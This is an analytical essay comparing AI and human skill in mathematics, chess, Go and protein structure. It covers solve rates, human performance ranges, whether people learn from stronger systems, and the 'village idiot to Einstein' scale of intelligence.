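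Speed alone doesn't explain a 6% solve rate under that comparison. Specialists have spent months, and in some cases decades, on many of these problems without solving them. If the models were only faster, with no better ideas per hour of thought, they should do best on neglected problems and badly on famous ones, where people had already put in far more hours than a model's attempt represents. Yet the models solved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems. The companies may have spent much more on those than on ordinary ones, which weakens the argument, but higher spending can't easily explain the results from single prompts.

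AI's breadth of knowledge is part of its mathematical skill. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), on the website Proofs and Prompts, collected mathematicians' responses to the October release. One of them, Roman Sauer, had developed a technique that replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another field, and had used it in a few unexpected places. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart", and called those solutions deeply creative. Few people know enough of both areas to try this, but a model trained on the literature of every field can try it routinely.

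The Riemann proof is a better example of scale, because no one person could write fast enough to produce it. Writing its 250,000 pages would take one person 68 years at ten pages a day, without a day off. However talented, a human mathematician would have to find a shorter proof.

Results per month therefore exaggerate the lead in skill. If OpenAI had posed 400 similar problems instead of 4,000, it would have had about 37 results to publish with the same model. Output could also fall even if skill doesn't. As djbinder points out, mathematics differs from Go because a theorem stays proved. Each solved problem leaves the list, and those that remain will tend to be the ones that current methods can't solve.

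### Against a human career

There is no good record of how many open problems mathematicians try and fail to solve, so nobody can compare success rates per attempt, only total output. Many thousands of mathematicians together resolved at most 31 of djbinder's top 100 problems in the 34 years before 2026, so almost every mathematician spends a whole career without resolving one, and resolving two would be extraordinary.

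Erdős, one of the most productive mathematicians in history, wrote about 1,500 papers over six decades, most of them with co-authors. OpenAI released 722 papers on its 372 problems in a day. Leech and colleagues judge that at least three of the results are at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The medal goes to at most four people every four years, and even for the best of them, one such result may be the high point of a career. These comparisons don't measure the gap between the model and a great mathematician on a given problem, because one person can't work on 4,000 problems at once.

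It is also becoming harder to measure what mathematicians can do without AI. Epoch AI's *AI in math* finds that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged some use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Any rise in human output after the spring of 2026 is therefore partly due to AI. Comparisons with unaided people have to use earlier years, when different problems were open.

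### Solving as a proxy for understanding

On 11 September 2026, about a week after AI had solved another of the field's biggest open problems, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration against using mathematics as a benchmark (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). They accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but object that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for insight. In the past, a solution to a famous problem almost always came with new ideas, which other mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying until they reached textbooks. The medallists fear that companies will produce true-or-false verdicts too quickly for this to happen, leave earlier work uncredited, and use up the problems that students would have learned from.

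This is mainly an argument about what mathematics is for, but it also affects the measurement. When only people solved problems, the number they solved was a fair guide to how well they understood a subject. It may be a worse guide for a system that works differently, so AI's lead in solve rate could be much larger than its lead in understanding, if it has one.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the best reply in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that the meaning of "understanding" has changed before. Mathematicians first accepted geometric construction, then symbolic calculation, and later computer-assisted proofs. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry,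 takes up thousands of pages written over decades, and no individual can fully absorb it. A community can still interpret such a proof, and Nguyen expects the same of proofs by AI.

The reply works well for the October release, whose papers are of ordinary length, but less well for the Riemann proof. Each part of the classification had at least one human author who understood it, whereas TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes the Riemann proof as unreadable to humans in its released form. Two days after the announcement, Marcus wrote that nobody had yet drawn general lessons from it about how to do mathematics.

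In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) takes a position between the two. He has no doubt that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are content to leave understanding to AI models as well. He and the medallists differ from the more optimistic respondents over that last possibility, because a model that can apply an idea to new problems may not need people to understand it first.

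There is a little evidence that models can already do so. According to Leech and colleagues, four other papers in OpenAI's release build on its new limit for the zeros of the zeta function. The limit seems to have needed few new concepts, since the paper that proves it describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The mathematician Frank Calegari nevertheless called it a very strong intermediate result, of a kind nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis.

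## How far apart beginners and champions are

The *human range* is the difference in skill between a beginner and the best human in a field. On the Elo scale, the best chess engine leads Magnus Carlsen by about two fifths of the human range. In Go, KataGo leads Shin Jinseo by about a twentieth of the human range when the lead is measured in handicap stones, but by an eighth to a third when it is measured by chances of winning.

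### Game depth and playing-level complexity

Cauwet and colleagues use two measures of the range. The *depth* of a game is the largest number of players who could stand in a line so that each beats the next at least 60% of the time. *Playing-level complexity* is the rating of the strongest player minus the rating of the weakest. If the Elo model holds and there are players at every level, either measure gives the other, because an expected score of 60% corresponds to a lead of:

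400 × log10(0.6 / 0.4) = 70.4 points

A range of 704 points therefore has room for ten steps, or a line of eleven players.

The backgammon champion Bill Robertie had earlier counted the steps from the world's best player down to an absolute beginner, but in his count each player beat the next 75% of the time. The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014) gives the results.

| Game | Robertie, 75% steps | Cauwet and colleagues, 60% steps |
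|---|---|---|
| Go | 40 | At least 40 |
| Chess | 14 | At least 16 |
| Checkers | 8 | At least 8 |
| Backgammon | 8 | At least 4 |
| Poker | 8 | At least 1 |

Go seems to have more than twice as many levels as chess, but the two columns are inconsistent. A 75% step is 191 points, or 2.7 steps of 60%, so Robertie's 14 for chess should become 38 in the second column and his 40 for Go should become 108. Cauwet and colleagues based their 40 for Go partly on European ratings. A member of a French mailing list had used those ratings to find 13 classes of player separated by 75% steps. Cauwet and colleagues multiplied 13 by 2.7 to get 35, then settled on 40 after considering other ratings and Robertie's figure. For Go on a 9-by-9 board, they report a range of 2,200 points and a depth of 14, although their formula gives about 31.

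The length of a contest also matters, because luck has less influence over a long match. Robertie treats a backgammon match of four or five hours as one contest, because a tournament chess game lasts about that long. *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* describes a hypothetical game with more luck, "coin-chess", in which a three-sided coin either awards the win to one of the players or makes them play a game of chess. To win 60% of these contests, a player has to win 80% of the chess games. A range of 2,000 points therefore contains 28 ordinary steps but only 8 steps of coin-chess, although the strategy to learn is exactly the same. An engine's 800-point lead shrinks from 11 steps to 3, but its share of the range hardly changes, which makes the share a better measure than the number of steps.

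Depth also doesn't measure difficulty. One commenter on the essay points out that the deepest game might be comparing heights, since exact measurements could give almost everyone alive a separate rank.

### The range in chess

If a beginner is rated 800 and the champion 2800, the human range is 2,000 points, or 28 steps, where a step is the rating gap at which the stronger player is expected to score 60%. An engine 800 points ahead of the champion adds another 11 steps, or 40% of the human range. The table shows how this percentage changes with the beginner's rating and the engine's true lead.

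| Beginner's rating | Range up to 2800 | Steps of 60% | Share equal to an 800-point lead | Share equal to a 471-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,800 points | 40 | 29% | 17% |
| 800 | 2,000 points | 28 | 40% | 24% |
| 1280 | 1,520 points | 22 | 53% | 31% |

Robertie rated a complete beginner at about zero. We get the figure of 1280 by starting with a rating of 800 and extending FIDE's March 2024 correction, which raised low ratings, down to that level. For the 471-point lead, we assume that only half of the engines' rating gains since 2006 carry over to games against people.

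All these figures depend on the Elo formula holding over the whole range, which is doubtful for large gaps. A draw counts as half a win in them. If each player had to win 60% of games outright, there would be fewer steps among strong players, who draw more often.

If the engine leads Carlsen by 800 points, its lead is about the same as Carlsen's over a strong club player rated 2000. If the true lead is 471 points, it matches his lead over a master rated about 2330. Carlsen would almost always beat either player, but neither is a beginner.

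Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, object to measuring from the worst player to the best, because a larger sample will usually include a better champion and a worse beginner. They instead measure the gap between a typical pair of players in levels. A player one level above another wins 73% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 174 Elo points. For 917 people who played chess online in 2016, the typical gap was 1.17 levels, or about 203 points, so an 800-point lead is about four times as large. But they warn that this figure depends on who plays whom. A group with similar ratings would make any engine's lead look bigger. The measure is also a poor guide to how much there is to learn, since the typical gap among captive hyenas competing for dominance was 101 levels.

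### The range in Go

Go ranks measure differences in skill in handicap stones. The European Go Federation (EGF) sets one amateur rank equal to 100 rating points. Its lowest possible rating is −900, which corresponds to 30 kyu, the usual rank of someone who has just learned the rules. A professional 9 dan is rated 2940, so the range is 38.4 amateur ranks.

By the 14-point rule, two handicap stones without komi make up for a gap of about one and a half ranks. If two stones made Shin and KataGo even, and Shin is at the 9 dan level, KataGo's lead is 1.5 ranks out of the 38.4 in the human range, or 4%. Counting two stones as two full ranks gives 5%.

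The share is much larger in chances of winning, because one rank makes more difference between strong players. Under the EGF's formula, the number of 60% steps between two ratings is:

steps = 7 × ln((3300 − lower rating) / (3300 − higher rating)) / ln 1.5

| Gap | Ranks | Steps of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 kyu to professional 9 dan | 38.4 | 42 |
| 20 kyu to professional 9 dan | 28.4 | 38 |
| 9 dan to a player 1.5 ranks stronger | 1.5 | 9 |
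| 9 dan to a player 2 ranks stronger | 2 | 14 |

KataGo's lead of 9 to 14 steps is 22% to 33% of the range from 30 kyu. These shares are probably too high, because the formula makes each rank worth more than the one below it until it breaks down at a rating of 3300. If two stones are worth 380 to 600 Elo points, which seemed plausible from games between professionals, the lead is 5 to 9 steps, or 13% to 20% of the range.

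Sources also disagree about the lower end of the human range. Labelle (2016), in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, notes that the American Go Association's system makes every rank worth about 270 Elo points. At that value, the human range would be about 147 steps, and KataGo's lead would again be 4% of it. Labelle considers 270 points clearly too much for weak players. With the EGF's formula, Go has 38 to 42 steps and chess has 22 to 40, so the human ranges of the two games may be more similar than the published depths suggest.

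People can cover much of the range with practice. If an ordinary adult could reach 1 dan, a rating of about 2100, after some years of serious study, a 9 dan professional would still be 8.4 ranks, or 21 steps, ahead. KataGo's 1.5-rank lead would be 18% of that gap in ranks and 45% in steps under the EGF's formula.

### How long AI took to cross the range

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that all humans fit into a narrow band on a scale of intelligence that includes animals. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the band is wide for tasks people care about. At most tasks, some people can do nothing, and others are spread over every level up to world champion. A 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, who were the most numerous. In one Putnam competition,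 a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The researchers and contestants were already skilled enough to enter their fields, so the whole population presumably varies more.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that AI took about 49 years to get from beginner to champion level in chess. The Bernstein program, apparently the first that could play a complete game, had a rating of about 800 in 1957. In 2006 the engine Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish list, above the highest human rating, Garry Kasparov's 2851. The starting point is uncertain, because the 800 comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find. Counting only to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 gives 40 years.

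Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that AI took more than 30 years to cross the range of human performance in Go, from some time before 1987 to AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie in 2017. Draughts also took over 30 years, but image recognition took only three years to go from untrained to trained human level (AI Impacts, 2020). In the video game StarCraft, programs took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020).

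Most of these examples are games, as AI Impacts acknowledges, and it isn't clear how much of the variation between people comes from general ability and how much from training. AI Impacts also warns against using the variation between existing minds to judge how hard it would be to build better ones. Harmful mutations arise in every generation and leave some people less able than others, just as breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse. But the effect of breaking a part is little guide to how hard it would be to design a better machine.

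Alexander had believed that the range of human ability was narrow, but in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) found AI's slow progress through that range in chess and other fields hard to explain. One possible explanation is that brains are badly suited to chess. Alexander compares a chess player to a child who can use a powerful gaming computer only to play Minecraft, and so has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. Weak players may be using very little of their brains' capacity, and masters much more. This would not explain why self-driving cars in 2017 also seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers, since people are well equipped for driving. Another possible explanation is that programs are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, which puts them in the human range on average.

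A commenter on Alexander's essay gives a more specific explanation for chess. Early programs examined every sequence of moves to a fixed depth, and each extra move multiplied the work, so even exponential growth in computing power increased the depth only steadily. If this is right, programs took 49 years partly because their method was inefficient, and a better one could have crossed the same range sooner.

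AI has progressed faster at the upper end in mathematics, going from the level of expert teams on FrontierMath in 2025 to near-perfect scores by September 2026. No rating scale runs from beginners to great mathematicians, so nobody can say what share of the human range this progress covers.

### Abilities that vary only two- or threefold

By contrast, the psychologist David Wechsler found small differences between people in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935). He collected around ninety studies of physical traits and abilities, including memory span and running speed, and calculated the ratio between the second-highest and second-lowest of every thousand people. Stephenson's review of the book lists ratios of 1.86 for pulse rate, 2.02 for the high jump, 2.50 for sorting cards and 3.81 for a difficult learning test.

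If people's abilities at a task differ only two- or threefold, a machine's lead can easily be many times the gap between the weakest and strongest people. Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, while an ordinary computer can store billions. Computers are also enormously ahead in arithmetic. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* attributes this to people using the brain's vast machinery to handle one digit at a time. According to the essay, people are less badly suited to chess than to arithmetic.

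Stephenson accepted Wechsler's ratios for physical traits but doubted them for mental ones. In an intelligence test for applicants to University College London, the second-lowest and second-highest out of a thousand scores were 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. A longer test with more questions would have made the ratio larger, because the weakest applicants seldom finished a question in time. The ratio therefore depends on what the tester chooses to count.

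Small differences in basic abilities can also produce large differences in results. Suppose a scientist's output is the product of eight factors, such as finding good problems, working quickly and writing clearly. Someone who is a third better than a colleague at each will produce about ten times as much (1.33 to the eighth power). Wechsler's small ratios in ability are therefore compatible with Shockley's large ratios in output.

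### The same lead on different scales

The chess engines' lead can look large or small compared with the human range, depending on the units.

| Scale | Beginner to champion | Champion to engine | Lead as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 2,000 points | 800 points | 40% |
| Material odds | 15 pawns | 1.3 pawns | 9% |
| Average move error | 0.130 | At most 0.050 | At most 38% |
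| Years of engine development | 49 | 20 | 41% |

The second row uses a curve that Labelle fitted to results at material odds. A pawn is worth about 58 rating points to players rated 800 and 414 to players rated 2800, so the engine's 800 points correspond to very little material. The curve is a rough guide and predates programs trained specifically for odds games. Kaufman estimates that one of the world's best players would need odds of less than a knight in a slow game, so the lead could be up to three pawns, or 20% of the range.

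For the third row, Regan's line linking ratings to move errors gives an average error of 0.180 scaled pawns per move for a beginner and 0.050 for a champion. The line is only a rough guide at ratings this far from those of the players Regan studied. An engine can't improve on the champion by more than 0.050, because errors can't be negative. If we divide the errors instead of subtracting them, the beginner's are 3.6 times the champion's, and the champion's could be ten or a hundred times the engine's.

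Development time is a crude measure of effort, since a year of work in 2026 involves far more computing power than a year in 1957. Years of human training can measure the distance from a beginner to a champion, but not from a champion to an engine, because no one has yet reached the engines' level by training.

Ratings are the right scale for predicting who wins an even game, and material odds for predicting how much extra material the weaker side needs. On Labelle's curve, Carlsen could start without his queen and a rook against a beginner and still be the favourite, while an extra pawn or two might be enough for him to hold his own against the engine.

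## Whether humans can understand and learn from the stronger system

Whether people can learn from a stronger AI system is a second way to judge its lead, separate from how much better it performs. A novice who loses to a chess champion can ask why a move was good, follow the answer and play better next time, while an animal can't follow a human's explanation at all.

The evidence so far suggests that humans can partly understand and learn from stronger systems. World-class chess players have learned some of an engine's ideas from examples, and professional Go players have made better moves since they began studying with AI. In mathematics, researchers simplified one major AI proof within days, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is too long for anyone to read.

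### Checking, explaining and producing

People can understand a move or a proof to different degrees. They may be able to *check* that it is right, *explain* it by giving a reason that also helps with new cases, or *produce* such moves or proofs without help.

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding one. A person can check a proposed answer to a 3-SAT problem by going through the conditions one by one, but finding an answer may mean trying an enormous number of combinations. Similarly, once a chess engine has shown a sacrifice and the ten moves that follow, a good amateur can often see why it works, even though they had no chance of finding it themselves.

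Explanations can also mislead. People can easily think of reasons for a move they already know is correct, and those reasons may not help them in the next game. A fair test of understanding therefore has to use new positions.

A failure to learn from an engine is also hard to interpret. Chess and Go engines give a move, an evaluation and a likely continuation, but no reasons, so people may fail to learn because the engine doesn't explain its moves. A human champion who only pointed at the right square would be a poor teacher for the same reason. Some of an engine's strength is calculation, so someone could know everything an engine knows about chess and still lose to it, just as a person who understands long multiplication can lose to a pocket calculator.

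### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's neural network, although the program never trained on human games.

The overlap between human and machine concepts is probably incomplete. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, in another network, which plays at grandmaster level. The test identified them with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people lack, or familiar ideas in a form that the test could not detect.

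Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for ideas that people lack and tried to teach them. When AlphaZero analyses a position, it chooses one line of play and rejects others. Let z⁺ be the list of numbers inside the network after a given move of the chosen line, and z⁻ the list at the same point in a rejected line. The researchers looked for a third list, v, with few non-zero entries, such that at every step:

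v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If the condition holds, the chosen line has at least as much of some quality as the rejected line at every step, and v is a candidate concept.

The next two tests removed more than 98% of the candidate concepts. In the first, the researchers showed example positions to an early version of AlphaZero and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. In the second, they kept only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

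Four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles then studied 13 of the concepts, three or four each. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
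| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If we treat the puzzles as independent, a difference as large as the one from 25% to 47% would arise by chance about one time in fifty. Schut and colleagues report stronger evidence, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But that standard error looks too small, because eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles can't give one below about 0.3 across 13 concepts.

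The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves, since all the examples involved moves that people find strange. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with such experienced players, but they can't rule it out. To test it, they could have had a second group of grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games. They made that comparison only with the early version of AlphaZero, which improved much less from random positions than from examples of a concept.

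One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. White stands better after this sacrifice, but would be lost if Black had not advanced the pawn. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

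The players could therefore produce some of AlphaZero's moves, at least with plenty of time to think. But the study counted a puzzle as solved if the answer matched AlphaZero's, and didn't test whether the players won more games. It also gave them examples without a full explanation, whereas a human teacher usually gives a novice both examples and a reason. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the examples of a concept have in common.

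### Human-and-engine teams

People who understand where an engine goes wrong should be able to improve its play by working with it. Garry Kasparov tried this in León, Spain, in 1998, when he and Veselin Topalov each used a computer during a match that ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the engines seem to have removed most of his advantage, although ten games are weak evidence.

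In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They used three ordinary computers and finished ahead of grandmasters who also had chess programs. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the programs, which is different from skill at chess.

A person changes the result only by overruling the engine. Suppose the person is right in a share r of these cases, gains an amount g when right and loses an amount l when wrong. The team is stronger than the engine alone only if:

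r × g > (1 − r) × l

If g and l are equal, a person who overrules the engine must be right more than half the time. Strong players could do this in 2005 because they knew long-term plans that engines misjudged. A person who overrules an engine rated hundreds of points above Carlsen will usually be wrong.

It is hard to say when people stopped improving the play of chess engines. According to the writer Kevin Kelly, human-and-engine teams won 53 games at a 2014 tournament and engines alone won 42, but these totals mean little without the number of games each side played. That year, Nakamura lost a match to Stockfish 3–1 with help from an older engine for part of it.

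Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines, is still a contest between teams of humans and engines. Nearly all games between its leading players now end in draws. That would happen if the humans added nothing, but also if both sides played so well that a small human contribution could no longer win a game. For ordinary positions, a reasonable guess is that people stopped helping sometime between 2014 and 2024.

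Humans might still help an engine in the kinds of position it plays badly. A chess player who recognises a fortress could stop Stockfish from giving up a winning position for one. In Go, a person who watched for rings of stones could probably save KataGo many games against the program trained to capture them. Nobody seems to have tested such a team.

### Human Go since AlphaGo

Go provides better evidence that people can learn from AI and then play well without it. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues compared more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman program would have chosen. They found that professionals made significantly better decisions after such programs appeared.

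The review *Computers and chess masters* describes another study, by Choi and colleagues, in which move quality was fairly stable until a free engine based on deep learning came out in early 2017. The improvement exceeded half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

The same review describes a natural experiment that suggests professionals improved because of AI. Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers did. Military service may also have left them less time to practise, so lack of AI may not be the whole explanation.

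Memory accounts for part of the improvement. Griffin (2026) reports in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* that professionals now memorise openings from AI, and that many say the first 50 moves of a game often match the AI's suggestions. But Scientific American reports that memorisation could not fully explain the better decisions that Shin and colleagues found. Moves nobody had played before also became more common, and contributed more to decision quality than familiar moves did.

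Professionals can play more new moves even as their openings become more uniform. An AI opening is new when the first professional tries it, but a year later everyone has copied it and it is routine. Once players leave the memorised sequence, they have to find good moves themselves, although the positions they reach may still resemble ones they have studied.

### How often Shin Jinseo matches AI

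According to a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League that Griffin cites, Shin Jinseo's moves match AI's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for all players in the study. In a game of 240 moves, each player makes 120, so Shin Jinseo would match AI on 45 moves and an average player would match it on 34. Either better memory for openings or better judgement later in the game could account for all 11 extra matches.

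The match rate is also a poor measure of strength. Two moves may be equally good, but only the engine's top choice counts as a match. Chess players rated near 2700 chose the engine Rybka's top move 56% of the time, but this doesn't mean they are closer to perfect play than Shin Jinseo is in Go, where positions usually offer many more legal moves and matches are harder. Long-term trends within one game are more informative. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep increase in agreement between human and AI moves since 2017, when a program similar to AlphaGo Zero became public.

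Copying AI has limits, as Shin Jinseo found before or during his 2–1 win over KataGo with a two-stone handicap. Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* quotes him as saying that he "simply copied AI moves", which led to heavy fighting and "frequent, easy losses". He lost only one game of the match, so he was probably describing practice games too. AI's move may be the best one only for a player who can calculate the fight that follows. A player who fully understood the move would know when to avoid it, and Shin avoided complicated fights in the two games he won.

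Ratings give a rough measure of how much the best human players have improved. Live in the Future puts Lee Sedol at about 3540 in 2016 and Shin Jinseo at 3697 in 2026, a gain of 157 points. If KataGo is 380 to 600 points ahead of Shin Jinseo, as the two-stone match might suggest, the best human has closed about 20% to 30% of the gap between Lee and KataGo in ten years. This assumes that ratings from 2016 and 2026 are comparable, and some of the gain may simply reflect Shin Jinseo's talent.

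Players find it much harder to say what they have learned. In an MIT Technology Review interview that Griffin reproduces, Kim Chae-young, one of the top female professionals, said that studying with AI is less about reasoning through each move than about "developing a gut feeling". Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says that top players can imitate AI's moves but haven't yet worked out the general principles behind them. Nicholas Tomlin, a computer scientist who has studied the concepts inside AlphaGo Zero, thinks players have so far learned only a small part of what they could learn from AI.

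Go professionals improved before anyone could explain why the new moves worked, whereas a student taught by an expert typically understands the reason first and learns to apply it later. Human experts also pass on some skills without explaining why they work, so the lack of stated principles in Go doesn't show that the ideas are beyond human understanding.

### Reading and simplifying AI proofs

Mathematicians should find it easier than Go players do to learn from AI, because a proof consists of reasons. A mathematician who can follow every step knows why the theorem is true, at least in a narrow sense. The AI proofs of autumn 2026 range from ones that specialists quickly improved to one that no person can read.

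The fastest success came after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, when researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Simplifying a proof is a stronger sign of understanding than checking it, because it requires knowing which parts of the argument are essential. But AI use was common among mathematicians by then, so the researchers may have had help from AI.

OpenAI's 372 results of 6 October needed more checking, and the company withdrew or repaired 17 of the proofs within days. Specialists could follow at least some of the arguments. The mathematician Roman Sauer, for example, could explain what was creative about how two of them used his own technique. One person reading at ten minutes a page could get through the 199-page proof about the zeros of the zeta function in about 33 hours.

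At the same speed, the 250,000 pages of the Riemann proof would take about 42,000 hours, or 21 years of full-time work. The Lean program can check every step far faster. People then only have to confirm that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the checking program is sound. They can be confident the theorem is true without knowing why.

Nobody had drawn general lessons from the proof two days after its announcement, but that was far too soon to conclude that nobody ever will. The proof might contain a short central idea surrounded by routine calculations, and mathematicians could extract that idea over months or years, possibly with AI's help. Or it might consist of a vast number of separate cases with no central idea. Even a better reader would then find no simpler explanation, so the proof's length would not show that human understanding is too limited.

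Unlike people who study with game engines, mathematicians who study with a language model can ask it what a step is for, request an easier example and check its answer against the proof. The model's explanation may not describe how it found the argument, but it can still be useful if it helps the reader prove something new.

### Where each field stands

The table shows how far people had got in each field by December 2026.

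| Field | Checking | Explaining | Producing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Usually possible once the engine shows its line | Partial, and mostly through examples | Some of AlphaZero's moves in puzzles, after teaching |
| Go | Usually possible with AI analysis | Partial, with few general principles | Better moves than before AI, but still below KataGo's level |
| Protein structure | By laboratory experiment | General reasons, but not the full route to a particular shape | Not without software |
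| Mathematics | By reading or with Lean | Often possible for shorter proofs, not yet for the Riemann proof | Simpler versions of some proofs, possibly with AI help |

Protein structure prediction fits this test least well, because biologists mainly want the shape and seldom try to learn AlphaFold's method of finding it. They do understand one of the main clues it uses, the way amino acids change together during evolution. The teams that improve on AlphaFold's results also understand the program well enough to give it better inputs and choose among its predictions. But they still couldn't predict a new protein's structure by hand, because no person could do the arithmetic in a reasonable time, even with a complete explanation of every step.

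## Comparison with the gaps between species

People who write about AI risk often compare a future AI's lead over humans with the human lead over other animals. This comparison usually assumes that all minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. But when researchers give apes, monkeys and small children the same tasks, the gaps between species range from large to nonexistent, depending on the task. Other animals cannot take part in chess, Go or mathematics, so the human lead over them in these fields cannot be measured.

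### The scale from village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky described the best-known version of the line in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He wrote that in everyday life people think of intelligence as running from the village idiot to Einstein. His own line has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, and continues far to the right. The two humans are almost at the same point because Yudkowsky measures distance by brain design. They have the same brain parts, and Einstein has at most some minor genetic improvements, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from either of theirs.

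The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement partly to science fiction, though he admitted that fiction is not evidence. He had read about brains the size of planets when he was twelve, so he did not see Einstein as the top of the scale.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote, as quoted on organism.earth, that a dumb and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds" when viewed less parochially. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, notes that Bostrom also expects the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence (a system that vastly exceeds human ability in virtually every area) to be larger than that between Einstein and the village idiot.

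*What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015) quotes a 2015 talk in which Bostrom described how long AI would take to reach each level on the scale. He said it would take many years to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee's, and more again to reach the village idiot's. It would then pass the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later".

Another version of the comparison is about power. The description of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate could come to depend on machines in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later called this "the gorilla problem". A commenter on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), an essay by the blogger titotal, argued that AI will be so much faster than people that we will be like plants to it.

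Yudkowsky's scale measures design, but similar designs can perform very differently. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, imagines a yard full of almost identical rocket cars, some of which reach hundreds of miles per hour while others barely crawl because their fuel tanks are broken. Repairing a broken one takes an afternoon, but an inventor whose first car crawls may be two centuries away from building a rocket car. Grace adds that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, yet nobody concludes that the two have similar abilities. Einstein and the village idiot could likewise be similar in design but very different in ability.

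Numerical scales don't clearly support Yudkowsky's picture either. The blogger Scott Alexander made up one set of numbers for his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) and another for *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, where he also compared brain volumes.

| Scale | Chimpanzee to lowest human | Lowest to highest human |
|---|---|---|
| Invented "IQ", 2016 | 30 | 140 |
| Invented "zoological IQ", 2017 | 30 | 150 |
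| Brain volume (46 men) | 550–775 cm³ | 450 cm³ |

Alexander offered the first two rows only as illustrations. In both, the village idiot is much closer to the chimpanzee than to Einstein, the reverse of Yudkowsky's diagram. The third row uses real measurements of brain volume. Brain volume is a very weak guide to intelligence, and Alexander expects it to understate the differences between people.

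The relative size of the gaps between species also depends on whether we subtract or divide. Alexander quotes a measure of brain size relative to body size that gives mice 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger than the gap between mice and chimpanzees if we subtract (5 against 2), but smaller if we divide (3 times against 5 times). A claim that AI's lead is as large as a species gap needs a unit, which the scale doesn't have.

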